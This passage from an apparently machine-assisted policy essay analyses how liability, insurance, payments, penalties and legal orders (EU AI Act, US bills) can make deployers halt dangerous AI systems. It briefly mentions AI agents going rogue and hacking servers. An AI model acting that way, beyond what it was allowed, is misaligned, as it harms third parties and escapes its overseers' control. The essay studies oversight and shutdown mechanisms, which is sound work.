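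Rivals that inspect one another might collude or set standards that newcomers can't meet. Friedman believes that genuine safety agreements would survive competition law, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. Even a whole industry can pay only so much, and Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. The scheme also depends on ordinary liability law, because rivals owe nothing unless a court first finds the culprit liable.

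### Can victims use a halt as evidence?

A deployer may fear that switching off its system will look like an admission of fault. Suppose the victims of an earlier accident are suing it for 60, and a halt would raise their chance of winning by 20 percentage points. Halting would then add 12 to the damages it expects to pay. A lone deployer that took everyone's losses fully into account would normally gain 9 by halting, so this fear alone would be enough to make it keep its system on.

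In American federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence removes much of this problem. If, after an accident, someone takes a measure that would have made it less likely, victims cannot use that measure to prove negligence or a defect. They may use it for other purposes, such as showing that a halt was possible if the deployer disputes that. State rules vary, and California's courts do not apply their version to strict product liability claims.

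The federal rule covers only measures taken after the harm in the case, so it doesn't cover an AI deployer's earlier precautionary halt. If a deployer halts in March because of a worrying test, restarts in April and causes an accident in May, the victims may be able to cite the March halt as proof that it knew of the danger. A deployer might therefore avoid a short halt, or avoid running the test. But continuing after a bad test is risky too, since the results and any staff warnings could also reach the jury. Strict liability reduces the incentive to stay ignorant, because the victims don't have to prove what the deployer knew.

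Most federal courts also let victims cite precautions taken by someone other than the defendant. If nine of ten deployers halt a system, victims could then cite those halts as evidence against the tenth, which gives it another reason to halt too.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive requires courts to consider recalls and other safety interventions when deciding whether a product was defective. This gives companies less protection than the American rule, although it doesn't make a recall an admission. Even so, a company with faulty products still in use may prefer a recall to many more claims.

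### The law in December 2026

The revised directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. Courts can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is probably right. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can collect the full amount from any of them.

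Only individuals can claim under the directive, and it covers injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. If an AI agent broke into a company's servers, the company would have to claim under a different law. The directive also doesn't usually make a bank or hospital liable for an AI system it merely uses, unless it has substantially modified the system.

A second law, the proposed AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue providers and deployers for negligence. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025, leaving such claims mostly to national law. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for EU rules after the year's incidents with AI agents.

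In the United States, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. But few precedents establish who pays for the actions of a rogue agent or how careful a developer must be, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law in Houston, has warned that an agent could commit what would be a crime if a person did it and leave nobody liable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

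The cases so far mostly concern chatbots and cars. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue Character.AI over her teenage son's suicide, treating its chatbot app as a product for claims about the app's design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeal court could review that question. In August 2025 a Florida jury decided a case about a car using Tesla's Autopilot system that had killed a woman at the roadside. It found the driver two thirds responsible and Tesla one third, and awarded about $243 million against Tesla, mostly in punitive damages. The victim was neither Tesla's customer nor the car's user, so this case is closer to the external harm in the running example.

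California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. But Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the state's 2025 AI safety law lost its liability provisions before it passed.

Members of Congress have proposed several federal rules:

| Proposal | Who would be liable | For what |
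|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (2025) | Developers, and deployers that substantially modify or intentionally misuse a system | Harm from defective design or missing warnings, among other things |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill (2026) | Developers and operators of AI agents | Hacking incidents |
| Trahan's draft CLAIM Act (2026) | Developers | Harm by their agents, even if they took reasonable care |
| Draft SAFE AI Act (2026) | Developers | Unintended actions by their models against third parties |

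None of these is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls the SAFE AI Act's liability regime "ambitious", but most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to come into effect. The draft also provides for civil penalties. Its sponsors describe it as a floor that states could build on (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

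Making developers liable gives them a reason to withdraw a dangerous model from every customer. It does less to make a bank switch off an agent misbehaving on the bank's own systems if the developer will pay for the damage. The AI LEAD Act partly covers this case. Deployers can ask a court to dismiss claims against them only if the developer is available and solvent, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025).

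Contracts can also defeat a law's purpose. The Future of Life Institute says that developers routinely use them to shift responsibility to smaller companies that have little ability to test or repair the model. If the contract only settles who reimburses whom, victims can still collect from the developer. If victims can claim only against a start-up with 25 in assets, the start-up has little reason to halt the system and the developer has even less.

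## Insurance and payment for stopping

A start-up that could never pay for a large accident can usually pay an insurance premium. If the law makes it buy liability insurance, which pays the people its system harms, part of the cost of a possible accident becomes a regular bill. This can make it more expensive to keep a dangerous system running. Another kind of insurance replaces the income a company loses while it is closed, which can make it cheaper to stop.

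### Pricing the danger

An insurer has to charge at least as much as it expects to pay in claims. Suppose the law requires a lone deployer with a 2% hazard to carry cover of 50. The premium is then at least 0.02 × 50 = 1, which is all the deployer earns. It also expects to lose 0.4 of its own money, so it halts. If it had no insurance and only 25 available for claims, it would keep running.

This works only if the insurer can tell dangerous systems from safer ones. Suppose that half of its customers have a hazard of 2% and the other half 0.1%, and that each decides as if it were the only one running:

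| | Deployer with a 2% hazard | Deployer with a 0.1% hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer charges each its own expected claims | Pays 1.00 and halts | Pays 0.05 and nets +0.93 |
| Insurer charges both the average | Pays 0.525 and nets +0.075 | Pays 0.525 and nets +0.455 |

With the average premium, the safer deployer subsidises the dangerous one, which keeps running.

The premium also has to fall when the system is off. A deployer that has paid for a whole year in January saves nothing on insurance by halting in March. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests basing premiums partly on how much a customer uses AI, with data from the model's provider. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, also wrote *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, which argues that even crude prices can help. A premium based only on a company's size and sector doesn't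 reward careful engineering, but it does make it more expensive to run more AI.

### Moral hazard

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once an insurer bears the losses. A deployer that owed 480 for an accident, and could pay it, would switch off a lone system with a 2% hazard. But if it has already bought full cover for the year, it again expects to lose only 0.4 by continuing, so it leaves the system running to earn 1. Insurance can therefore remove the incentive to stop that liability created.

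A common remedy is a deductible, the part of each claim that the customer pays. Here it would have to be more than 30 to make the deployer halt, and a deployer with only 25 couldn't pay it. Smaller deductibles can still encourage precautions that cost less than a halt. Muermann and Kunreuther (2008) found in *Self-Protection and Insurance with Interdependencies* that deductibles can partly correct the tendency to take too few precautions when one party's carelessness endangers others.

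An insurer can also make halting a condition of cover. A policy might exclude any accident after the system failed a safety test, unless the deployer had switched the system off and repaired it. A rich deployer would then face the full 480 again and stop. A deployer with 25 would still gain 0.1 by running without insurance, so the law would also have to require insurance. Cyber insurers already set similar conditions when they refuse to cover companies that let staff log in with only a password.

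The insurer then has to find out whether its customers comply. A yearly questionnaire would miss a fault that appeared in the second month. Trout and colleagues recommend frequent technical tests and, later, data from providers and cloud companies showing which safeguards a customer has switched on. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), the start-up Harbor plans to watch every AI agent a client runs, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk. An insurer with that much control could stop an agent without relying on the client to do it.

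### When losses come from someone else's system

Insurance against a company's own losses does less to encourage precaution when those losses can start at another company. In Kunreuther and Heal's airline example, screening costs 185 but saves an airline only 180 if the other airline doesn't screen. An insurer that covers just one airline can therefore cut the premium by no more than 180, which is too little to pay for screening. One insurer covering both airlines could require both to screen and cut each premium by 200. The insurer would still profit, because its expected claims would fall by 280 per airline.

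The gap is wider in the running example, if all ten deployers are running and each insures its own loss of 20. When one halts, its expected claims fall from 3.66 to 3.33, so its insurer can offer at most 0.33 to replace the 1 in income it gives up. If a single insurer covered all ten and they all halted, its expected claims would fall from 36.6 to zero, which is more than enough to repay their total lost income of 10.

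Kunreuther and Heal explain that insurers usually pay for their own customers' losses no matter who caused them, partly because causes are hard to prove. With liability insurance, if victims can trace the harm to whoever caused it, that party's insurer pays instead.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recommends requiring the leading AI developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through one mutual, an insurer that its customers own together. A developer could not meet the requirement with an insurer that it alone owned, because it would be promising to pay itself.

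### Did cyber insurers improve security?

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and computer failures, is the most relevant experience. Pain and Romanosky (2026), writing for the Geneva Association, an insurance research group, cite a 2024 survey in which 76% of companies had increased their security spending to apply for cover. The survey came from Sophos, which sells security products, and higher spending doesn't necessarily mean fewer break-ins. Pain and Romanosky also report that insurers still struggle to tell how risky each customer is, and that about a third of respondents in another survey didn't know whether their policy included free help managing risk.

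Security Boulevard (2024) describes a Forrester survey in which 25% of large companies with their own cyber insurance policy said they could detect a breach within seven days, compared with 19% of those without one. The difference is small and may arise because companies with better security find it easier to get insurance.

The insurance broker Marsh combined companies' self-assessments with claims records. Companies that rehearsed their response to a cyberattack were 13% less likely to suffer a serious incident, Recamara reports in *Incident response planning linked to fewer cyber insurance claims*. Insurers could use such findings to decide what to require, but the figure doesn't show that insurers persuaded any company to rehearse.

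Trout and colleagues compare the 20 largest cyber insurers in the United States. In 2019, the share of premiums paid out in claims was 53 percentage points lower in the best quarter of these insurers than in the worst. In 2020, when ransomware attacks surged, the gap grew to 74 points. They attribute this partly to the security measures that the better insurers demanded. But they sorted the insurers by the same result they were comparing, so they would have found a gap even if it were all due to luck. An insurer can also cut its claims by turning away risky customers, which does not reduce the danger.

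In a survey of German businesses, insured companies' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250%. This is encouraging, although insured companies may have been more careful from the start. Insurers probably got many companies to spend more on security, but the evidence that this prevented attacks is weak.

Competition also limits what insurers can demand. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025) describes how early cyber insurers assessed customers' security in person, then settled for light questionnaires when they were competing hard for business. An insurer that required a deployer to halt its AI system could lose that customer to an insurer that didn't.

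### Nuclear operators that insure one another

American nuclear operators avoided some of this competition by forming a mutual insurer. Many had no insurance for lost income at the time of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, according to Marsh's *5 lessons from the three mile island nuclear accident*. The following year the industry formed Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which provides that cover as well as extra property insurance.

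Membership of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants, is voluntary in theory. But Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), writes that a plant outside the institute would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Plants can't go without insurance, because the NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of property cover at each site.

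Nuclear insurers also seem to have judged the danger well. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers' premiums have varied by up to about 40% depending on what engineers found at a plant. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that surcharges by American Nuclear Insurers, a pool that covers harm to the public, matched the institute's safety scores fairly well. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected one serious accident every 400 years of reactor operation, whereas a government-commissioned report had estimated one every 20,000. Later accident records showed that the insurers were closer.

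Serious incidents have become much rarer since 1979, but it is unclear how much insurers contributed, because the regulator tightened its rules and operators gained experience over the same period. Nuclear operators also had more reason to be careful than the deployers in the running example, who each bear only 4% of the harm from an accident. The NRC says that insurers paid about $71 million in claims and litigation costs over Three Mile Island, while cleaning up the plant cost around $1 billion, so most of the measurable loss was at the plant itself.

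### AI insurance in 2026

Ordinary business policies previously did not mention AI, so they could cover harm from it even though insurers had charged nothing for the risk. Insurers call this "silent" cover. Trout and colleagues estimate that such policies accounted for over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026.

Insurers have begun to remove coverage for harm from AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional wording that excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Several large insurers filed their own exclusions, and Trout and colleagues report that US regulators approved more than 80% of these forms. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November the exclusions were spreading to professional liability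 policies too.

John Doyle, the head of Marsh, reported "very limited claim activity to date" and warned that broad AI exclusions could cause confusion (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). As a broker, Marsh earns money when companies can buy cover.

Some insurers sell dedicated AI policies with limits of up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues estimate that the largest deployments will need 10 to 100 times as much coverage. In the running example, $50 million is about a tenth of the harm that an accident does to others.

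Insurers worry most that one model could cause many claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 2% chance of a $1 million claim. It expects to pay $20 million. If the companies' failures are independent, it has less than one chance in 10,000 of paying more than $40 million. If they all use the same model and fail together, it has a 2% chance of paying $1 billion. Three providers account for over 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Using several providers may not solve the problem, because research by the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen found that losses can still be linked (Rosanes, 2026, *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*).

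For now, insurers cope by setting low coverage limits and excluding large failures at model providers. This protects the insurers but also removes their financial reason to warn every customer when a popular model turns out to be faulty. An exclusion may make a deployer more careful, but only if the deployer has read its policy and has enough money to lose.

More insurance could also increase the number of dangerous systems in use. Trout and colleagues want better cover partly so that more companies will adopt AI, and they cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders had deliberately slowed its introduction because they feared errors. If insurance removes that fear without making the systems safer, it discourages halting.

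### Paying farmers to stop

Governments already pay some businesses to stop. When bird flu reaches a poultry farm, officials in the United States and Britain have the remaining birds killed to protect other farms. They compensate the farmer for the birds they destroy, but generally not for birds the disease has already killed. Bird flu can kill most of a flock within days, so a farmer who reports it late gets less money. Without compensation, some farmers would not report an outbreak.

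But compensation can also weaken prevention. Keeping wild birds and dirty boots out of a barn costs money, and a farmer gains less from it if the government will pay for an infected flock. Between 2022 and the end of 2024, bird flu struck more than 60 American commercial poultry farms at least twice. The Department of Agriculture then began requiring many farms to pass an audit of their precautions before they could get compensation again. Repeated outbreaks don't prove carelessness, since some farms are near lakes where wild birds gather. Farmers also still have some reason to prevent disease, because the compensation doesn't cover income lost while their barns are empty.

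### How much to pay a deployer

In the running example, a deployer nets 0.60 by continuing when the other nine have halted. Paying it slightly more than 0.60 is therefore enough to make halting the better option for it, and spares everyone else an expected loss of 9.6.

The size of the payment also affects prevention. Suppose that the 2% hazard comes from a fault that the deployer could have avoided, and that a sound system would earn 1 with no danger:

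| Payment for halting | What the deployer does if its system is faulty | How much worse off the fault leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Continues | 0.40 |
| 0.65 | Halts | 0.35 |
| 1.00 | Halts | 0 |
| 1.20 | Halts | It gains 0.20 |

A payment of 0.65 hardly weakens prevention, because the deployer had little to lose from the fault. A payment that replaces all its income removes the incentive to prevent faults, and a larger one rewards the deployer for having a fault. As with the poultry farms, a fund could also refuse to pay deployers that had skipped basic safety tests.

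### Who would pay?

The nine deployers that have already halted could pay the tenth to halt. This would cost each of them about 0.07 and save each an expected 0.4. But if only the last deployer to halt is paid, each has a reason to hold out. Offering each of the ten 0.7 avoids this, and is enough to make each one halt whatever the others do. It costs 7 in total and saves outsiders an expected 55.

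A government could therefore justify the expense, though taxpayers might reasonably object to paying profitable companies to stop endangering them. The industry could instead pay through a levy, as Dutch livestock farmers do for part of the cost of controlling animal diseases. Kunreuther and Heal note that a fine gives the same incentive as a subsidy, but costs nothing if everyone complies. A refundable deposit works similarly. If each deployer paid in 0.7 and lost it by running a system that had failed a safety test, the last one running would net −0.1, so it would rather stop. Somebody would need the power to make every deployer pay.

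A liability insurer might also pay for a halt. With cover of 50 and a hazard of 2%, it expects claims of 1 from a lone deployer, so it saves 0.35 by paying 0.65 to stop the system. Marine insurers have long reimbursed shipowners for reasonable spending to prevent a loss that the policy covers. But at a hazard of 1%, the insurer expects claims of only 0.5, while the deployer wants more than 0.8 to stop. The system would keep running even though the expected loss to everyone combined is 5.

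Ordinary insurance for lost income seldom covers a precautionary halt, because it usually pays only after damage has closed a business. Pain and Romanosky expect insurers to offer more tailored policies, including cover for enforced shutdowns. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that insurers took heavy losses when COVID-19 lockdowns closed many businesses at once, and that some who thought they had excluded pandemics lost in court. A fault in a popular model could likewise lead thousands of deployers to claim for lost income in the same week.

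### Catching false claims

A deployer could exaggerate its income, claim for a system it was about to retire anyway, or take the money and secretly keep the system running. Someone might launch a dangerous system to collect a payment for stopping it. A fund could guard against this by covering only systems that had been in regular use for some time, basing payments on audited past income, and having an outside tester confirm the fault.

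It is easier to check that a system is off with some deployers than with others. If a bank buys access to a model, the provider's records show whether the bank is still sending requests. A laboratory that runs its own model keeps its own records, so an inspector would need access to its computers.

Investigating a claim takes time, and a deployer that expects to wait a year for its money may not risk halting. To avoid such delays, some cyber insurers are considering policies that pay an agreed sum as soon as a defined event occurs. For AI, that event would have to include the halt itself, because a policy that paid out whenever a provider announced a fault would also pay deployers that ignored the warning and kept running.

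## When the law orders a halt

A levy or a deposit works only if someone can make every deployer pay, and a government with that power could also order every deployer to stop. A mandated suspension is a halt that a law requires or an authority orders. Compulsion raised participation in the Takata recall and in childhood vaccination, but car owners and parents had something to gain by complying. AI deployers may have more reason to resist.

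### Why a deployer might want an order

In the running example, each deployer gains $2.66 million from an order that stops all ten, although any one of them would lose by stopping alone. The order has the same effect as a pact to stop, but no deployer can block it by refusing to agree.

The same can happen when firms choose a release date. In the earlier example from Choi and colleagues, two firms rush because their systems rest on the same technology. By the paper's formulas, each expects to earn 0.175 of one period's full-market profit. If the law made both wait, each would expect to earn 0.225.

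A deployer that says it would stop if the others did should welcome a legal order to halt, but only if the order covers every deployer. In the earlier displacement example, in which nine halt and most of their work moves to a more dangerous tenth, each of the nine expects to lose about 4.2, which is worse than having no order. The American directive that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 in June 2026 had this weakness because it applied to only one company's models.

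Deployers also have to expect large losses of their own. If each would lose only 4 in an accident, they would all lobby against an order, so an order may be most justified when no company asks for one. If each would lose 55, a brief order could be enough, because no deployer would gain by restarting alone and the halt would continue after the order lapsed.

### An order or a price

A government could instead charge deployers for running a risky system and let each decide whether to stop. The economist Martin Weitzman compared the two approaches in 1974 for a regulator that doesn't know firms' costs. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) summarise his finding in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that setting the quantity is better when marginal costs are fairly flat, because a small mistake in the price then causes a large change in behaviour.

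Take again the ten AI trading systems that can set off a crash when six or more are running, but suppose that the crash would hurt only outsiders. The regulator wants five to stop. It sets a charge using its best guess of what the deployers earn, but they actually earn 10% more:

| | Expected incomes from 0.91 to 1.09 | Expected incomes from 1 to 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Charge for running a system | 1 | 10 |
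| Deployers that stop if the guess is right | 5 | 5 |
| Deployers that stop if incomes are 10% higher | 0 | 5 |

When incomes are similar, the charge fails completely and the market may crash. An order allowing only five systems would have worked.

A charge does better than an order when incomes vary widely and each system adds about the same harm. Suppose the deployers in the right-hand column run systems like those in the running example, each exposing others to an expected loss of about 9.6. A charge of 9.6 stops the five that earn least. An order to stop all ten would also halt the other five, which would lose 75 in income to prevent an expected loss of only 48. In the running example, the choice hardly matters, since each deployer earns 1 and a charge of 0.7 would stop them all.

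Liability also puts a price on risk. Choi and colleagues show that it gives a single firm the right incentive if the firm's share of the harm equals its share of the benefit. If customers gain 0.5 for every 1 of profit, the firm should pay for two thirds of the harm. But liability set this way doesn't stop rivals from racing. Stopping the race would require a smaller first-mover advantage or less similar technology, and governments have few ways to bring about either. Choi and colleagues therefore see a case for direct regulation.

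### Disagreement about the danger

Making deployers pay for harm also fails if they underestimate the hazard. A lone deployer that owes full compensation should switch off a system with a 2% hazard. But if it thinks the hazard is 0.1%, it expects a total loss of only 0.5, less than the 1 it earns by running the system, so it leaves the system on.

Guerreiro and colleagues base their case for orders on this problem. In their model, one developer can release an algorithm to everyone, test it on a limited number of users or hold it back, and can change that decision in a second period. The developer bears only part of the harm and tends to be more optimistic than the regulator. A tax charged after the harm gives the right result only if the two agree about the risk. A tax charged in advance could correct for the developer's optimism, but the regulator can't observe that optimism, and if optimists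 owed more tax, every developer would pretend to be worried.

Their solution has two stages. The regulator first either allows full release or limits the developer to a test. It then uses the results to approve wider release or order the developer to withdraw the algorithm. The largest permitted test is

(αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α)) · κ

up to a maximum of κ. Here N is the population, κ is the number of testers that guarantees an answer, and α, which is below 1, describes how the chance of an answer grows with the size of the test. Λ is the expected value of the information divided by the expected cost of exposing one more user.

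Suppose N is 1,000,000, κ is 100,000 and α is 0.5. A regulator that estimates Λ at 0.1 allows 25,000 testers, which gives a 50% chance of an answer. A more optimistic developer that estimates Λ at 0.2 would want all 100,000. Nobody needs to know the developer's estimate for the limit to work, because every developer at least as optimistic as the regulator tests on exactly the number allowed. The limit also works when the developer could never pay for the harm.

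Guerreiro and colleagues found in a 2023 version of the paper that neither mandatory testing nor regulatory approval was enough, and that testing combined with liability came close to the best result. The newer conclusion rests on generous assumptions. In the model, the regulator's beliefs are the right ones for judging the outcome, there are no rivals, and withdrawing the algorithm stops further harm. If a release can't be undone, as when a company publishes an AI model's weights, the regulator can decide only once.

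### What makes an order stick

An order needs a penalty behind it. Let g be what a deployer gains by defying the order, d the chance that the authority catches it and F the penalty. The deployer complies if

dF > g

If the other nine have halted, a deployer gains 0.60 by secretly running its system. With a 20% chance of detection, the penalty must therefore be above 3. The figure changes with what the deployer expects of the others:

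| What the deployer expects | Gain from defying | Penalty needed at 20% detection | Penalty needed at 50% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other nine halt | 0.60 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| The other nine defy the order | 0.67 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| The other nine halt and 80% of their work moves to it | 3.9 | About 20 | About 8 |

With a penalty of 3.1, each deployer would do what it expected the rest to do, so they could all comply with the halt or all defy it. Raising the penalty to 3.4 rules out universal defiance, as long as no work moves.

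Mass defiance may also overwhelm the authority. Suppose it has a 20% chance of detecting each offender but only enough lawyers for one case per period. If all ten deployers defy the order, each has about a 9% chance of being taken to court, and the penalty has to rise to about 7.5.

A penalty can't usefully exceed what the deployer owns. A deployer with 25 in assets will comply if the chance of detection is above 2.4%, or above about 16% if it would gain its rivals' customers by not halting. As with payments for halting, compliance is easiest to check when a provider hosts the model, but with a legal order the authority can also require the provider to cut off access.

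### How sure must the authority be?

Suppose the authority suspects that all ten systems share a fault. If they do, each has a 2% hazard, and the expected loss to everyone is 91.5. If they don't, they are harmless. Stopping them costs 10 in income either way, so the order is worthwhile if the chance of the fault is above about 11%.

An authority that acted on evidence this weak would be wrong nearly nine times in ten, and would soon look foolish. The threshold also depends on what customers lose. If they gain 4 for every 1 that deployers earn, a halt loses 50 in total and is justified only if the fault is more likely than not.

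Waiting for better evidence has its own price. If the period is a year and the fault is real, the ten systems do the following expected damage before the authority acts:

| Delay | Chance of an accident | Expected loss to everyone | Income the deployers keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks | 1.2% | 5.8 | 0.6 |
| Four months | 6.5% | 32.6 | 3.3 |
| A year | 18.3% | 91.5 | 10 |

If an investigation will settle the matter in four months, switching the systems off until it ends causes a loss of 3.3. Leaving them on causes an expected loss of 32.6 multiplied by the chance that the fault is real. Suspending them is therefore better when that chance is above about 10%, and a mistaken suspension loses a third as much as a mistaken year-long ban. This assumes that the authority lifts the order if it finds no fault.

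### Drafting the order

A national authority knows its own hospitals and banks, but a central one can more easily confront a provider whose model is used in many countries. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, divides supervision between the two levels. With some exceptions, the AI Office in Brussels alone supervises providers whose systems run on their own general-purpose models, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most other cases, including a bank that uses software it bought. If a national authority suspects a company under the AI Office's supervision, it can ask the Office to step in, but the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

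The authority also needs grounds to order a halt. Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, a national authority must evaluate a system once it has "sufficient reason" to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. If the authority finds that the system breaks the AI Act, it must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If the company doesn't, the authority must impose provisional restrictions itself. The article sets no deadline for finishing the evaluation, so a dangerous system could keep running longest during that stage.

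An order can cover one system or every system that shares a model. If a bank has carelessly connected a sound model to its payment system, only that bank needs to stop. If the model itself is faulty, stopping one bank achieves little, because customers will meet the same fault at other banks that use the model. The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request that a general-purpose model's provider restrict, withdraw or recall it. Such an order reaches every business that depends on the provider's servers, and can take away thousands of useful services at once.

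That makes exemptions tempting. In the running example, a hospital should keep its system if a year without it would cost patients more than about $10 million, the expected harm from one system running alone. The chance of an accident is 2% with one exemption and 5.9% with three. Exempting a task is safer than exempting an organisation, because a hospital that needs AI to spot strokes may not need it to book appointments. The AI Act's rule on when deployers must suspend a system has no exception for hospitals. The European Commission's text of the rule protects police forces' sensitive operational data.

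A company needs a way to challenge an order, but if it can keep the system running during the appeal, it has an incentive to draw the appeal out. The delay figures support halting the system at once and holding a hearing soon after. EU product law normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, except in urgent cases. The AI Office must send preliminary findings before it formally declares a breach, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the Office's fines.

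The conditions for restarting are the hardest part of a halt order to write. The public would want a lone system off if its hazard were above 0.2% per period. To show with 95% confidence that the hazard is lower, deployers would have to run the system for about 1,500 periods without an accident, which is impossible during a halt. The order should instead name the fault, the repair and the test that the repaired system has to pass. The AI Office can accept a company's commitments, make them binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments or gave misleading information, or if the facts change.

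### Europe's duty to suspend

Article 26(5) of the AI Act makes deployers responsible for deciding when to halt a high-risk system. If a deployer has "reason to consider" that using the system as instructed may endanger people, it must suspend use and promptly tell the provider or distributor and the relevant authority. The Act makes a concession to banks on monitoring, but they must still suspend a system in these circumstances.

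This duty doesn't apply yet. The July amendments postponed it, partly because the technical standards were late:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Authorities' powers under Article 79 | 2 August 2026 |
| Duty to suspend high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| Duty to suspend high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Compliance for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

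According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, the authorities received their powers in August 2026. Most of the detailed rules for high-risk systems take effect well after that, so the authorities have fewer breaches to find until then. Older private systems are exempt from those rules unless their design changes significantly after the rules take effect. A bank that buys credit-scoring software in November 2027 may be able to use it for years without any duty under the Act to suspend it, which gives the bank a reason to avoid major improvements.

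One country's halt can extend to every member state. A provisional measure stands if nobody objects within three months. If there is a dispute and the Commission finds the measure justified, every member state must restrict the system, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 81*. If the Commission finds it unjustified, the country that acted must withdraw it.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, a deployer that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. With a 20% chance of detection, a €15 million fine has an expected cost of €3 million, five times what a deployer in the running example gains by defying an order. For small and medium-sized companies, however, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. A company with a turnover of €10 million therefore risks at most €300,000, which is less than it gains by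 defying the order, even if detection is certain. Authorities should consider what the company earned from the breach, whether it reported itself and whether it acted intentionally, but they can't exceed the limit. Most of the penalties chapter has applied since August 2025, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, but deployers can't be fined for failing to suspend a system until the duty to suspend begins.

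The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover. This should be enough to make a conglomerate halt one dangerous product. But a laboratory whose only income is from one model, and which keeps more than 5% of its revenue after running costs, would rather pay than halt the model, unless the Office also used its other powers.

### Three proposals in the US Congress

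Guerreiro and colleagues describe the United States as relying mainly on liability after harm occurs. Three proposals in Congress would bring it closer to the European approach. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and the regulator could block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Main sponsor or sponsors | How it differs |
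|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

None of the three current proposals was law in early December 2026. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs had released the outline of the SAFE AI Act only on 19 November. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, was meant to replace varying state rules with uniform national ones (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026), but none of the current proposals would override stronger state laws.

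Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Formal rules would still help a company that has to stop, because it would know in advance which evidence counts and where to appeal. The three proposals concentrate on developers and their models, so they would do less about a hospital that keeps using a sound model dangerously.

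### A reason not to look

A duty that begins when a deployer has "reason to consider" a system dangerous can make it unwise to find out. Suppose the other nine deployers have halted, and the tenth thinks there is a 50% chance that its system has a fault with a 2% hazard. A free test would reveal the fault, and a repair costing 0.1 would halve the hazard, saving the deployer 0.2 of its own expected loss. The test is then worth the following to the deployer:

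| Rule if the test finds the fault | Expected gain from testing |
|---|---|
| No duty to suspend | +0.05 |
| Suspend for the rest of the year | −0.30 |
| Suspend for two weeks and repair | +0.03 |

If the law doesn't require a deployer to halt a faulty system, the deployer tests the system and repairs it. If finding a fault means a year-long suspension, the deployer prefers not to test, so the fault remains and the law has made the system more dangerous. A short suspension with clear conditions for restarting keeps testing worthwhile, so those conditions affect whether deployers find faults at all.

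The AI Act partly protects against deliberate ignorance. Deployers must monitor their systems and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, and authorities consider negligence when they set fines. A court might also decide that a deployer had reason to consider a danger recorded in logs it never read. But a deployer can follow the monitoring instructions exactly and still avoid the one test that would expose a problem.

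Requiring the test is more reliable, because an authority can tell whether a test took place more easily than whether a deployer suspected something. If the authority catches 90% of the deployers that skip the test, a penalty of about 0.34 is enough in this example. The results should go straight to the authority so that the deployer can't hide them.

### Mistakes, incumbents and foreign rivals

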